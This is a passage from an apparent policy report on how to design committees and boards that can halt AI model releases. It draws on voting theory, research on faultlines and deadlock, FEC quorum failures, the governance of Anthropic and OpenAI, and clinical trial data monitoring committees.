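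Members are more tempted to free-ride when their votes are less likely to decide the result. With the same accuracy as before, a given member's vote decides the result about 40% of the time on a body of five with a two-vote threshold, and about 14% of the time on a body of nine with a four-vote threshold. A member of the larger body who skips the chapter on biological weapons is therefore much less likely to change the outcome by doing so.

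*Optimum committee size* (Karotkin and Paroush, 2003) examines what happens to Condorcet's result when members become less competent as the group grows. Even a modest loss of competence can cancel the benefit of adding members. Suppose that each member of a body of nine works less hard than each member of a body of five, and so votes to stop a dangerous model 60% of the time instead of 70% and a safe one 25% of the time instead of 20%. If a false release does 100 times as much harm as a false halt, errors by the body of nine do 361 units of harm per 1,000 releases, compared with 319 for the body of five. The larger body also releases more than three times as many dangerous models.

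Other theorists have reached the same conclusion about size. Gerardi and Yariv (2004), in *Committee Design in the Presence of Communication*, found that the best committees are limited in size even when members can talk to each other. They also found that the best design may deliberately use less than all of what members know, to keep them motivated to find things out. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2020), in *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, let members choose how accurate their information would be, with each improvement harder to achieve than the last, and found that the committee most likely to choose correctly is small.

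None of these theories gives a number that a company could write into its rules, because the best number depends on how hard it is for members to get information and how much they care about the result. The theories do suggest changes a company could make. Staff could read and test on the members' behalf, which would make it easier for each member to become informed, and Gersbach and colleagues studied payments that could encourage members to learn more.

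### Groups of four and eight

There is little laboratory evidence on board size, but one experiment compared groups close in size to real bodies that can halt a release. In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan (2008) recruited 252 students at the University of California, Berkeley, to act as central bankers in groups of four or eight.

The students set an interest rate for 20 simulated quarters, trying to keep unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2%. At some point in the first ten quarters, government spending changed permanently and moved the economy away from these targets. The students had to detect this change despite random fluctuations and respond to it. They lost points for missing either target and each time they changed the rate, and they earned money based on their score. Each student played 12 rounds alone, then 12 with the group, then 12 more alone.

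Groups scored an average of 86.6 out of 100, and individuals 81.1. In an earlier experiment at Princeton, groups of five also scored higher than individuals, 88.3 to 85.3. In both experiments, groups waited for no more data than individuals did before acting.

Doubling group size made much less difference. Groups of eight scored 2.3 points higher than groups of four, and the gap shrank to 1.3 points after Blinder and Morgan adjusted for how well the members had played alone. Larger groups are also more likely to include one very good player, so adjusting for the best player's score cut the gap to about one point, too small to rule out chance.

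The smaller and larger groups reacted equally fast, and their first move was equally likely to be in the right direction. The larger groups did slightly better, partly because they made about 0.27 fewer interest rate changes per game, compared with an average of about 2.25. Appointing the best individual player as leader, with a double score and a casting vote, did not improve results.

Blinder and Morgan offered several reasons why the larger groups' advantage was so small. The ideal size might be about six, between the groups of four and eight they compared. Those sizes may also be too close together to show a difference, or the benefit of extra members may run out quickly when everyone does the same job. They expected the benefit to last longer on committees whose members specialize.

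The students also all saw the same figures during group play. Under the voting arithmetic, extra members add little when everyone relies on the same evidence, so we would expect the small gap. But the game had quick feedback and frequent, reversible decisions, whereas a halting body makes a few large decisions and may never learn whether a halt was right. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about rare disasters, but better evidence that going from four members to eight makes little difference to a group that discusses a shared problem.

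### Members who want different things

Most of this theory assumes that members share a goal and differ only in what they know, but disagreement about goals can sometimes help. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues) models a committee that can keep gathering information until enough members agree on one of two choices. More varied preferences, or a rule requiring more votes, led to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. Simple majority was more vulnerable to impatient members, who could end the inquiry early. Impatient members could also cut a review short on a body facing a launch date, although every extra week of deliberation delays a model that is probably safe.

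Zhao (2018) found in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity* that, for a given voting rule, a more polarized committee gathers more information. Zhao's ideal committee requires unanimity. One member leans moderately toward one decision and in effect decides, while the others strongly oppose that member and supply the information. On a body that can halt a release, this could mean one moderate supporter of release, with committed skeptics as the other members gathering the evidence. The design works only if opponents respond to disagreement by finding evidence. Members of a real board may instead stop listening to one another or vote with whoever appointed them.

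## What splits a board into factions, and what the split does

If the members of a halting body vote with whoever appointed them, they no longer judge independently, as the voting arithmetic assumes they do. They form factions, subgroups whose members share a background or a sponsor and tend to vote together. Suppose a body of five contains a faction of three and a faction of two, and each faction votes as one person would, with the same chances as before of voting to halt a dangerous model (0.7) and a safe one (0.2). If a halt needs two votes, either faction can stop a release, so the body stops 91% of dangerous models and 36% of safe ones. Five independent members would do better, stopping 96.9% of dangerous models and 26.3% of safe ones. If a halt needs three votes, the larger faction decides every case.

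Adding members doesn't help if they join factions too. Nine members in three factions of three, with a threshold of four votes, need two factions to agree. They stop 78.4% of dangerous models and 10.4% of safe ones. Five independent members who need three votes do better on both counts, stopping 83.7% and 5.8%. The figures for factions are a worst case, because a faction whose members pool what they know should judge better than one person.

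### When differences line up

In 1998 Lau and Murnighan proposed looking at several differences among a group's members at once, instead of one at a time. They called a line that could divide a group into subgroups a faultline. A faultline is strong when several differences divide the members in the same way. The table shows two imaginary boards whose members differ in profession, sponsor (a safety trust or the company's investors) and age.

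| Member | Board with a strong faultline | Board with crossed differences |
|---|---|---|
| A | Researcher, trust, 40 | Researcher, trust, 60 |
| B | Researcher, trust, 40 | Researcher, investors, 40 |
| C | Researcher, trust, 40 | Researcher, investors, 60 |
| D | Executive, investors, 60 | Executive, trust, 40 |
| E | Executive, investors, 60 | Executive, trust, 60 |
| F | Executive, investors, 60 | Executive, investors, 40 |

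Each board has three researchers and three executives, three members from each sponsor, and three people of each age, so the two boards would score the same on a simple count of diversity. But the first board splits into the same two camps whether the difference is job, sponsor or age. On the second board, C has something in common with everyone except D.

The most common measure of a faultline, known as Fau, is the largest share of the differences among members that any division of the group in two can account for. On the first board, separating A, B and C from the rest accounts for all the differences. On the second, dividing by profession accounts for all the differences in profession but only a ninth of those in sponsor and a ninth of those in age, an average of 41%. Dividing by sponsor or by age gives the same average, and no other division gives a higher one.

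A faultline may have no effect for years. Researchers call it dormant until members notice it and start to see the group as separate camps, and active after that. On a body that can halt a model release, a disputed launch could easily activate it.

### What the tests found

The best-known summary of the early evidence, Thatcher and Patel's *Demographic Faultlines* (2011), is no longer usable. It combined 39 studies covering 4,366 teams and reported that strong faultlines increased conflict and reduced cohesion and performance. Thatcher and Patel retracted it after finding errors that they believed might affect its conclusions, according to Retraction Watch's *Doing the right thing*.

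*A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature* (Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) replaces a much smaller earlier analysis and combines 168 studies covering 24,953 teams. Teams with dormant faultlines had more conflict, but dormant faultlines harmed performance and members' satisfaction only through active faultlines. Once the researchers had accounted for active faultlines, teams with dormant ones were better at sharing and discussing information. Faultlines based on demographic traits, such as age, sex and race, were the most likely to become active.

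Dormant faultlines were associated with worse performance in other teams, but not in boards and top management teams. Senior people may be better at working across a divide, or company results may depend on too many other things for the effect to show.

*How Surface-Level and Deep-Level Faultlines Influence Team Performance through Subgroup Formation* (Zhang and Chen, 2023) traced the same process through 96 studies. Visible faultlines, based on differences such as age or education, correlated weakly with subgroup formation (0.13). Subgroups correlated with poorer team interaction (−0.32), and better interaction correlated with better performance (0.33). Multiplying the three correlations gives roughly −0.014, close to the paper's estimated indirect effect of −0.015. Visible faultlines therefore do very little harm on average, because no step reliably leads to the next.

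Hidden differences, such as those in values and attitudes, correlated more strongly with subgroups, at 0.49, though that figure comes from only three samples. Visible faultlines had a correlation of 0.25 with subgroups in teams that had worked together for less than a year, compared with 0.08 in longer-lasting teams. Hidden faultlines, by contrast, seem to become more harmful as members learn what their colleagues think.

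Zhang and Chen found that one type of faultline improved teamwork, the type based on visible differences relevant to the task, such as training and work experience. Faultlines based on hidden differences about the task, such as how committed members are to its goals, made teamwork worse. On a halting body, the difference between a biologist and a computer security expert is visible, but a disagreement about how much risk the public should bear may stay hidden for months.

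### Members who represent someone

These averages come mostly from teams whose members did not represent anyone. Joint ventures are closer to a halting body with several sponsors, because each parent company appoints some of the managers. Li and Hambrick (2005) studied 71 joint venture management groups in two waves in *Factional groups*. When the two factions differed more in their demographic traits, they had more conflict over the task, more emotional conflict and less cooperation, and the ventures performed worse.

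Hambrick, Li and colleagues (2001) had argued earlier that gaps between the two sides of a joint venture can give its managers a basis for healthy debate. Large gaps can also cause personal conflict and arguments about the work to make each other worse until the managers stop functioning as a group.

The relative size of the factions matters too. Polzer, Crisp and Jarvenpaa (2006), in *Extending the Faultline Model to Geographically Dispersed Teams*, studied 45 teams of graduate students from 14 schools in ten countries. The teams split by location, which raised conflict and reduced trust. The split was strongest when a team consisted of two equal subgroups, each in one place, and when everyone in a subgroup had the same nationality. Students working at a distance are a poor model of company directors, but boards that are supposed to balance interests are often designed with two equal camps.

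Dutch pension funds have boards of that kind, with some members representing employers and others representing employees. Veltrop and three colleagues (2015) measured the differences between the interest groups on these boards and asked members whether they saw their board as divided. Members were more likely to see a split on boards with stronger faultlines between the interest groups. Boards seen as split were rated less effective by their members and had worse financial results. According to *Upper Echelons Heterogeneity*, a review of 35 studies of faultlines in boards and top management teams, this is the only board study of them to test whether a faultline was active.

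The damage was smaller on boards that regularly reviewed how they worked together. The survey cannot fully separate cause from effect, since members of a struggling board may notice camps because things are going badly. It is still the best evidence on this question because it covers real boards and sponsors, as well as the step between the split and the damage.

Shared goals can also limit the damage. In a 2016 study of social enterprises, Crucke and Knockaert found that boards whose members represented different stakeholders developed faultlines and served their organizations less well, but that this effect was weaker when members agreed on the organization's purpose.

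### Employee representatives as a bloc

Germany offers the largest natural test of two blocs on one board, because employees elect half the supervisory board at large companies. Petry reports in *The wealth effects of labor representation on the board* that Gorton and Schmid (2004) found that equal representation reduced company performance and value, while another study found a positive effect at moderate levels of employee representation. In most of these studies, the companies with equal representation are also bigger, so a researcher can mistake the effect of size for the effect of employees on the board.

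Petry avoided part of this problem by looking at share prices on the days investors got news about boards. Between 1998 and 2008, a company's share price fell sharply relative to the market when employee representatives joined its board for the first time. When they left a board for good, the price rose by almost as much. Adding employee representatives to a board that already had some made no significant difference. Petry concluded that coordination costs come mostly from the arrival of a second camp and increase very little as it grows.

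Petry's other result fits this less well. When news of the 1976 law reached the market, share prices fell at companies expected to gain five or more employee representatives, even though employees there already held a third of the seats. The German companies near the 10,000-employee threshold also did worse with 16 directors than with 12, although employees held half the seats at both sizes.

Share prices also measure only what investors expect to lose. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, whose study Sadowski reviews, used a 1994 reform that let new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees leave employees off the board, while older ones had to keep a third of the seats for them. They compared companies formed up to two years before and after the change, with limited liability companies, which the reform did not cover, as a control. Employee representation did not reduce investment, and the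 companies that had it produced more value per worker. But employees with a third of the seats cannot block a decision on their own, so the study is better evidence about giving a bloc a voice than about giving it half the votes.

### What a unanimous vote can hide

Gorton and Schmid also found that most German supervisory boards decide unanimously, even though they are made up of two opposed camps. In 2005 and 2006 Raabe, whose work Sadowski summarizes, conducted 89 anonymous interviews with supervisory board members at the largest listed companies and found that most boards insisted on consensus. If the employee side resisted a candidate for the executive board, the company usually withdrew the candidate. Boards also preferred to settle executives' pay unanimously. Open splits came mostly during heavy restructuring, when the chair used a casting vote.

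Conflict on these boards took place before the vote, in the two sides' separate meetings. Management could win employees' consent with concessions on matters where employees had no legal say. Sadowski cites another study in which employee representatives rejected a management proposal only when they were sure of support on the shop floor. Personnel managers used the employees' votes in favor to make their own decisions look legitimate. Dissenting votes were therefore rare and understate how much these boards disagreed.

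The same count would be zero on a board that never argued. Members may have found nothing wrong with a proposal, failed to read it closely, or deferred to a chief executive they liked. Petry sees German unanimity as a possible sign of costly bargaining, but the vote alone isn't enough to tell that apart from simple agreement.

This makes unanimous approvals by a halting body hard to interpret, even apart from the risk that members share a mistake. Suppose the OpenAI committee had approved 20 releases in a row by five votes to none. It might have persuaded the company to fix a serious problem before each vote, or approved every model with little scrutiny. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know how many releases the company delayed, changed or withdrew after the committee's questions. Members could also write down a provisional view before they meet, and the body could later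 publish how many of those views changed, which would be better evidence of real discussion than a unanimous vote.

### Disagreement about the work and about people

Some kinds of disagreement are the reason for having a committee, so researchers distinguish task conflict, which is about the content and goals of the work, from relationship conflict, which is about personalities. Some also distinguish process conflict, about how to do the work and who does what, and status conflict, about members' rank in the group. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2025) combines 268 samples of teams to see how each type relates to performance, updating a 2012 analysis by de Wit and colleagues.

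| Type of conflict | Correlation with performance, 2012 | Correlation with performance, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Relationship | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| Process | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| Status | Not studied | −0.38 |

Early theorists expected task conflict to help, but De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, found a clearly negative correlation, which Yuan and colleagues give as −0.23. The 2012 analysis found almost no correlation, and the latest found a small negative one.

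The variation in task conflict's effect across teams matters more than the average effect. Yuan and colleagues estimated that the correlation between task conflict and performance lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80% of settings, so arguing about the work does serious harm in some teams and helps in others. For process and status conflict, the whole range was negative.

Task conflict was more strongly linked to poor performance in larger teams and in samples where it tended to occur together with relationship conflict. The link was also stronger when team members rated their own performance, which suggests that it partly reflects unhappy teams judging themselves harshly.

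The finding on process conflict may be the most useful of these for a halting body, because written rules can prevent much of that conflict. If members have to work out during a disputed launch who may see the test results, how long a review may take and whether an absent colleague can vote, they will be arguing about procedure instead of the model. The side that loses the argument may then suspect that the other chose the procedure to get its way.

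### The case for a divided body

Most of this research defines success as output or profit, and a body that exists to halt model releases will sometimes reduce both when it does its job. Such a body has little reason to exist if its members never disagree, and the public would have no reason to feel reassured if they all got along well with the chief executive.

Some evidence suggests that divisions within a board can improve oversight. *Upper Echelons Heterogeneity* describes a 2024 study by Xue and colleagues, who found that companies were less likely to commit financial fraud when inside and outside directors differed more from each other. The effect was weaker when the outside directors sat on many other boards. Shin and You (2023) found that whether chief executives kept their jobs was more closely linked to company performance when boards had faultlines based on knowledge and experience.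 In some theoretical models, a polarized committee also gathers more information.

Other board studies in the review point in the opposite direction. Vandebeek and colleagues (2021) found that boards with strong faultlines were less likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor results, especially if they had several committees and no formal evaluation of their own work. Shin and You found the same for demographic faultlines. A board whose members distrust one another can be easier for a chief executive to handle than a united one.

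A plausible way to reconcile these findings is that the effect of a split depends on where it falls. A split between management and outside directors may help the outsiders keep their distance from the people they supervise, while a split among the outsiders lets management work with one camp against the other. Researchers have hardly tested this, since 16 of the 17 board studies in the review did not distinguish independent directors from executives. Still, it fits the needs of a halting body, which must be separate from the company's executives but able to act together.

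The amount of division matters as well. Tuggle and colleagues (2010) found that boards with weak faultlines in their members' knowledge discussed new business opportunities more than boards with none, while boards with strong faultlines discussed them less. Members who know different things have more to discuss, until the differences are large enough that they start defending their own side.

### Whether size or the allotment of seats matters more

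Small groups are more likely to have strong faultlines by chance. Suppose half the members of a group are researchers and half the members come from each of two sponsors, with the two traits unrelated. The chance that all the researchers come from one sponsor and everyone else from the other is 1 in 3 for a group of four, 1 in 10 for six, 1 in 35 for eight and 1 in 126 for ten.

Findings on size are only partly consistent. *Upper Echelons Heterogeneity* reports that in earlier analyses, teams of more than six tended to have weaker faultlines than smaller ones, but Ali and Ayoko (2020) found that both small and large boards had stronger demographic faultlines than medium-sized ones. Advice based on size would therefore be vague and would conflict with the finding that task conflict does more harm in larger teams.

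The calculation also assumes that traits coincide by chance. If a safety trust always picks researchers and investors always pick executives, members' backgrounds will always match who appointed them, whether the body has four members or forty. This is the main reason to think that how seats are allotted predicts splits better than size does. The studies of joint ventures, student teams, Dutch pension funds and German share prices all found effects that depended on who the members were or whom they represented. No study has compared the two explanations directly, but a designer who can change only one thing should change how members are chosen.

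With one seat vacant, Anthropic's board has three directors chosen by the Trust and three from the founders and investors, the equal division that Polzer and colleagues found most harmful. Filling the seat would make the groups unequal in size but would not remove the division. However, the directors' professional backgrounds do not divide the same way. Two of the Trust's choices, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former Microsoft chief financial officer Chris Liddell, share a background with the executives they supervise. That makes a split between the two groups less likely, but it may also make these directors less inclined to question a launch.

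Three sponsors may cause less friction than two, because members have no single rival group to compare themselves with, but two sponsors can also ally against the third. Smith School of Business' *Three's a Crowd?* lists cliques, hidden free-riding and higher coordination costs among the risks of joint ventures with several partners.

The Trust itself and OpenAI's committee are less likely to split into factions, because their members come from such different professions. The trustees elect their own successors, so they may come to agree over time by choosing people like themselves. OpenAI's full board did split in 2023 over whether to dismiss Sam Altman, though probably more because its members viewed the company differently than because of the board's size.

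The riskiest design would give half the seats to safety researchers chosen by a trust and half to commercial directors chosen by investors. Members would then be divided the same way by profession, sponsor and belief about the danger of AI, and each would know from the first meeting which side to take. A company that wants both safety and business knowledge could ask each sponsor to nominate at least one researcher and one person with business experience. It could also keep its chief executive out of the selection, since Kaczmarek and colleagues found stronger faultlines on boards whose chief executive sat on the nominating committee.

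## Deadlock, ties and the outcome when no decision is reached

A board split into equal camps can fail to decide because of a tie or a deadlock. In a tie, members disagree about a proposal and neither side has enough votes to win. In a deadlock, the board fails to adopt a change that every member thinks is better than the status quo. A casting vote settles a tie but not a deadlock, because in a deadlock most members have voted against the change.

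### Why directors reject a change they all prefer

*Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) models mathematically how boards become deadlocked. At each of two dates, a board of three or more directors votes by majority to keep the current policy or adopt one alternative, such as a new chief executive. All directors value a candidate's quality equally, but each also gets a private benefit from a chief executive of the kind they favor. An activist investor's representative may want someone who will sell off divisions, and a director who works at the company may want an insider.

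At the second vote, the majority picks the higher-quality candidate, because only a minority of directors favors any one kind. Directors can anticipate this at the first vote. If they appoint a good chief executive now, a later candidate of their favorite kind will have to be even better to win. If they keep a bad one, almost any later candidate can win.

Suppose three directors each favor a different kind of chief executive, and quality runs from 0 to 10. The current chief executive has a quality of 2, the available replacement has a quality of 4, and neither is the kind any director favors. Before a second vote, another candidate will appear, equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 10. For each director, there is a 30% chance that this candidate is the kind they favor, which would be worth 20 points to them. The period after the second vote is longer, so directors give it four times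 the weight.

| For each director | Keep the present chief executive (2) | Appoint the replacement (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality now | 2 | 4 |
| Chance that the next candidate wins | 80% | 60% |
| Expected quality later | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Expected private benefit later | 0.8 × 0.3 × 20 = 4.8 | 0.6 × 0.3 × 20 = 3.6 |
| Total, with later counted four times | 2 + 4 × 10 = 42 | 4 + 4 × 9.4 = 41.6 |

All three directors therefore vote to keep a chief executive who is half as good as the replacement. Shareholders, who care only about quality, would get 22.8 points from that choice and 27.2 from choosing the replacement.

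Long tenure makes deadlock more likely because it gives the later period more weight. If these directors counted the later period only twice, the totals would be 22 and 22.8, and they would appoint the replacement. Donaldson and colleagues conclude that term limits and frequent elections can reduce deadlock, although short terms also have drawbacks.

Directors with different aims block candidates because they are unsure of getting their way later. If two of the three directors favored the same kind of chief executive, they would control the votes now and later and have no reason to block anyone now. But they would then pick a favorite over a better candidate. Shareholders do better with a board of mixed aims when the private benefits are small, and with a united majority when those benefits are large.

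Deadlock occurs only when directors' private benefits are very large. In the example, a director's benefit from getting a favored kind of candidate is twice the difference between the highest and lowest quality. The model also has one favored kind for each seat, so on a larger board the next candidate is less likely to suit a given director. With the same qualities and weights, deadlock requires a private benefit of at least 16.5 points on a board of three and 27.5 on a board of five. The model is therefore a warning about members' aims, but it gives little guidance on how many members a board should have.

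The same reasoning can produce too much change. If the current chief executive had a quality of 4 and the alternative a quality of 2, the three directors would vote for the alternative, because they would be easier to replace. Donaldson and colleagues call this anti-deadlock. They suggest that it may explain why some boards dismiss a chief executive before finding a successor. They also suggest that supermajorities and other rules that make change harder can help counter it.

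### Uber's search for a chief executive

Uber looked for a new chief executive in the summer of 2017, after Travis Kalanick resigned. Kalanick remained one of its eight directors, and a candidate needed five votes. Donaldson and colleagues quote a Bloomberg report that a majority for any candidate looked difficult, and that some people thought Kalanick would prefer a weak chief executive because that would improve his chance of a comeback. Meg Whitman, a leading candidate, withdrew and described the board as "still too fractured to make progress" on the issues that mattered to her. The board chose Dara Khosrowshahi, Expedia's chief executive, at the end of August.

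A director who wants a weak chief executive because weak ones are easy to replace fits the model exactly. But the evidence that this was Kalanick's motive is second-hand, and the directors also disagreed openly about who would be best, which is an ordinary reason for a board to split.

There is little evidence beyond single cases. In a 2014 survey by the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, 67% of directors reported that their board had been unable to decide some issue. The paper says that 30% had met a dispute that threatened the company's survival, but the researchers' own summary, *Deadlock on the Board* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives 37% for the same survey. Between 2004 and 2006, 166 directors publicly resigned from US boards over disputes. These figures show that boards often get stuck, but they do not show that directors block options they prefer.

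The summary also cites two studies linking a wider mix of directors' skills and experience to less strategic change and lower company value. Companies choose their directors, so endogeneity is a problem for both studies. The model is also about directors with different aims, and people with different skills can want the same thing. The faultlines that researchers measure only partly capture differences in aims.

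### When a halting body could deadlock

In the board-voting model, deadlock depends on decisions that last, because a board whose members have different aims always picks the better option if it votes only once. A vote on one AI release is close to a one-time vote, since the next AI model will get its own. Deadlock is more likely over decisions that carry forward, such as which safety tests an AI model must pass or who chairs the body. Three members could all think a proposed testing standard is better than the present one, yet each vote against it in the hope of passing a preferred version later.

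Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which should reduce this temptation. But Donaldson and colleagues note that term length has less effect on directors who care what happens after they leave. People who join a safety body probably do care.

In the model, deadlock never occurs if each director has one kind of policy they fear rather than one they favor. Their best protection against the feared policy is a current policy good enough that nobody will want to replace it, so every director votes for the better option. A member who worries most about biological weapons and one who worries most about loss of control could therefore agree on a strong standard, as long as neither is attached to a particular method of testing.

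Donaldson and colleagues also describe a 2017 model by Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak in which directors turn down an investment they all think is good, because they expect it to be managed in ways they dislike once new information arrives. Members of a halting body might likewise refuse to release an AI model they all consider safe enough, because they doubt they could agree to withdraw it if problems appeared.

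### How the default settles a tie

When a release vote is tied, the outcome depends on what happens by default. If a four-member body needs three votes for any decision, a two-to-two split holds the model back when release requires approval. The same split releases the model when it goes ahead unless the body votes to halt it, even though the members' judgments are the same.

If each member again has a 0.7 chance of voting to halt a dangerous model and a 0.2 chance of voting to halt a safe one, a body of four splits evenly on 26.5% of dangerous models and 15.4% of safe ones. The default outcome applies in those cases.

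| Rule for a body of four | Result of a 2 to 2 vote | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A release needs three votes | Halt | 91.6% | 18.1% |
| A halt needs three votes | Release | 65.2% | 2.7% |

Whether a tied vote should halt or release a model depends on how much harm each error would do. If 2% of models are dangerous, the odds that a model is dangerous after a two-to-two vote are about 1 to 28. Halting on a tie is then better if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 28 times as much harm as halting a safe one.

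The default also determines who gains from delay. On a body of five with a quorum of four, two members can prevent any vote by staying away. If a halt needs a vote, those two can get a model released this way, and if a release needs approval, they can block it indefinitely. They don't have to give a reason in either case.

According to the summary of the deadlock research, a chief executive who helps choose directors may favor people who don't get along, since a divided board will struggle to dismiss anyone. At an AI company where a halt needs a vote, a chief executive who wants to launch would likewise benefit from a quarrelsome halting body. If releases need approval, the same chief executive would want members who agree easily.

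The effect of a deadlock can also reverse at launch. If a body must approve a release, a deadlock before launch blocks it, but a deadlock after launch leaves the model in use. For a deadlock to halt the model after launch too, the approval would have to expire after a fixed period unless the body renewed it.

In a 2016 model by Dziuda and Loeper, voters repeatedly choose between the same two policies. Each voter has a veto, and the policy in force stays as the default if they cannot agree. Voters therefore try to establish the policy they usually prefer as the default, or keep it there, even when they think the other would be better for now. If a body that can halt a release needs a unanimous vote of its members to change its default, the default may never change, because the members it favors have good reason to refuse.

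### Six seats and four votes

The US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has for decades taken no action by default when it cannot reach a decision. No party may hold more than three of its six seats, and every ruling needs at least four votes. These rules protect candidates from a commission run by their opponents, but they also let three commissioners block any investigation, which benefits the accused.

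Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer, told Michigan Public (2025) that the commission often deadlocks and that it "was not accomplishing very much" of value even with all its seats filled. He is also a critic of the commission, and now runs the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter enforcement. In 2020 AllSides' *The FEC is back, but challenges await the divided commission* described the four votes needed for investigations or major fines as unlikely, because the two parties' commissioners disagree about how to enforce the law. A count of three-to-three votes would understate the effect of this division, since commissioners have little reason to press a case they expect to lose. In this report's terms, most of these splits are probably ties, because the commissioners want different things.

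Vacancies have done more damage to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) than split votes. The FEC went 262 days without a quorum in 2019 and 2020. When Allen Dickerson left on April 30, 2025, three commissioners remained, and the FEC lost its quorum for the fourth time in its 50-year history, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Federal Election Commission Loses Quorum*. Another departure that October left two commissioners.

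NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reported that, a year into the gap, the commission could not investigate, issue fines, write rules, give formal legal guidance or hold public meetings. In April, the FEC told a federal court in a *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026) that it lacked the four votes it needed to authorize its defense in a lawsuit. Weeks before the November midterms, it still had two members and election spending was projected to set a record, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026).

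President Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in February 2026. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved them on party lines on December 1, and that the full Senate was due to vote on them on December 7 as part of a group of more than 100 nominees. By then the commission had lacked a quorum for 19 months.

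Confirming both would give the commission two members from each party, and every action would need all four votes. Shana Broussard, the commission's chair, wrote in her *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026) that six commissioners would be best, "but we'll take four." If each commissioner independently supported an action 70% of the time, the action would get the four votes it needs 74% of the time with six commissioners, 53% with five and 24% with four.

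A halting body that fixes its threshold as a number of votes has the same weakness. If a halt takes three votes out of five seats, two vacancies mean that all three remaining members must agree, and a third vacancy makes a halt impossible. A threshold set as a share of the serving members would avoid this, though one or two people could then control the decision. The FEC can pursue some old violations once it has enough members again, but no later vote by a halting body can recall a model that a developer published for anyone to download during such a gap.

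### Ways to break a tie

**An odd number of seats** is the simplest way to prevent ties, but it works only when everyone votes. If each member of a five-person body misses one meeting in ten, an even number of people will attend about a third of the time. A single vacancy also leaves an even number of members, as on Anthropic's seven-seat board.

An odd number of seats helps prevent ties only under majority rule. If two votes halt a release and fewer allow it, every vote count leads to a decision, whatever the size of the board.

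On supervisory boards where employees hold half the seats, German law gives the chair a second vote if a motion ties twice. The chair normally comes from the shareholders' side, because shareholder representatives choose the chair if the board can't elect one by a two-thirds majority. On a board of 20, shareholders who vote together can therefore win by 11 votes to 10. Chairs seldom need the extra vote, but employee representatives negotiate knowing that it exists.

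A four-member halting body whose chair breaks ties stops 78.4% of dangerous models and 10.4% of safe ones, the same as three members deciding by simple majority. The fourth member can add knowledge to the discussion, but the extra vote does not reduce errors. The chair also becomes the most important appointment, and a company that chose the chair could undo much of the body's independence.

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, its charter gave its chief executive a second vote. According to loops, the chief executive could use it only if they were a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Wanting a profitable launch would probably not count as a conflict, since other shareholders would profit too.

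This is the worst of these devices for release decisions, because it gives the deciding vote to the person whose plans the board is reviewing. It also overrides a cautious default, because it can turn a tied vote on a Risk Report into an approval.

It is uncertain whether the rule survived the listing. On October 7, loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before the sale. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that the company made its public debut in November. The prospectus cover sets out the new share classes and who elects the directors but does not mention tied board votes. The rule is therefore best read as the one in force before the listing.

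In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic also planned to give employees a special class of stock to break ties on some corporate issues. According to the prospectus, the co-founders do not receive these shares, which carry votes only on certain limited matters. Employees would cast these votes as shareholders, so the votes would not settle a split among directors over a release.

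Most US states have laws on deadlocked companies, and these often let a court dissolve the company. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, the Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian to run a company if its directors are too divided to reach the required vote, its shareholders cannot end the division, and the business faces irreparable harm. In 2015 the court appointed a custodian to sell TransPerfect, a translation company whose two founders had fallen out, and the sale closed in 2018.

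A remedy that takes years cannot resolve a dispute over a launch due next week. The test also concerns harm to the business, so a deadlock that keeps a profitable model off the market is more likely to meet it than one that allows a dangerous release. And the law covers a company's directors and shareholders, so it would not obviously help if the trustees of a separate body such as Anthropic's Trust could not agree. A body that can halt releases therefore needs its own rules for resolving ties before the first disputed release.

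## Committees that stop things in medicine and online speech

Medical researchers have long written down in advance how a committee should decide to stop something. Since the 1960s, outside experts have monitored the results of some clinical trials in progress and told the organizers when to stop.

### Data monitoring committees

In a typical drug trial, patients randomly receive either the new drug or a comparison treatment, and neither they nor their doctors know which. A data monitoring committee reviews the unblinded data, meaning the results separated by treatment, and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. About 40% of trials in the main US registry report having such a committee, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols.

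A trial's sponsor, often a drug company, usually appoints the members of the data monitoring committee but does not see the unblinded comparisons they review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends in its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) that only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its analyses have access to these comparisons. A sponsor who knew that the drug was failing might recruit different patients or change what the trial measures.

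A trial committee knows more than the company it advises, and gets its figures from a statistician who should be independent of that company. A body that can halt an AI release knows less than the developer, which has seen every test result before the body meets and chooses which ones to show.

Trial committees have less formal power than a body that can order a halt, because the sponsor makes the final decision. But when a committee issues a safety warning, the sponsor must investigate whether the events behind it are reportable to the FDA. The FDA also asks sponsors to report every safety recommendation, including those about less serious harms.

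### How many members a trial committee has

A committee may have as few as three members, according to the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). Sponsors usually want the smallest group that has all the necessary skills, because smaller meetings are easier to arrange. The FDA suggests some redundancy when a trial is complex, is long enough that members may leave, or requires such frequent meetings that some members will miss them. It does not argue that more votes make a recommendation more accurate.

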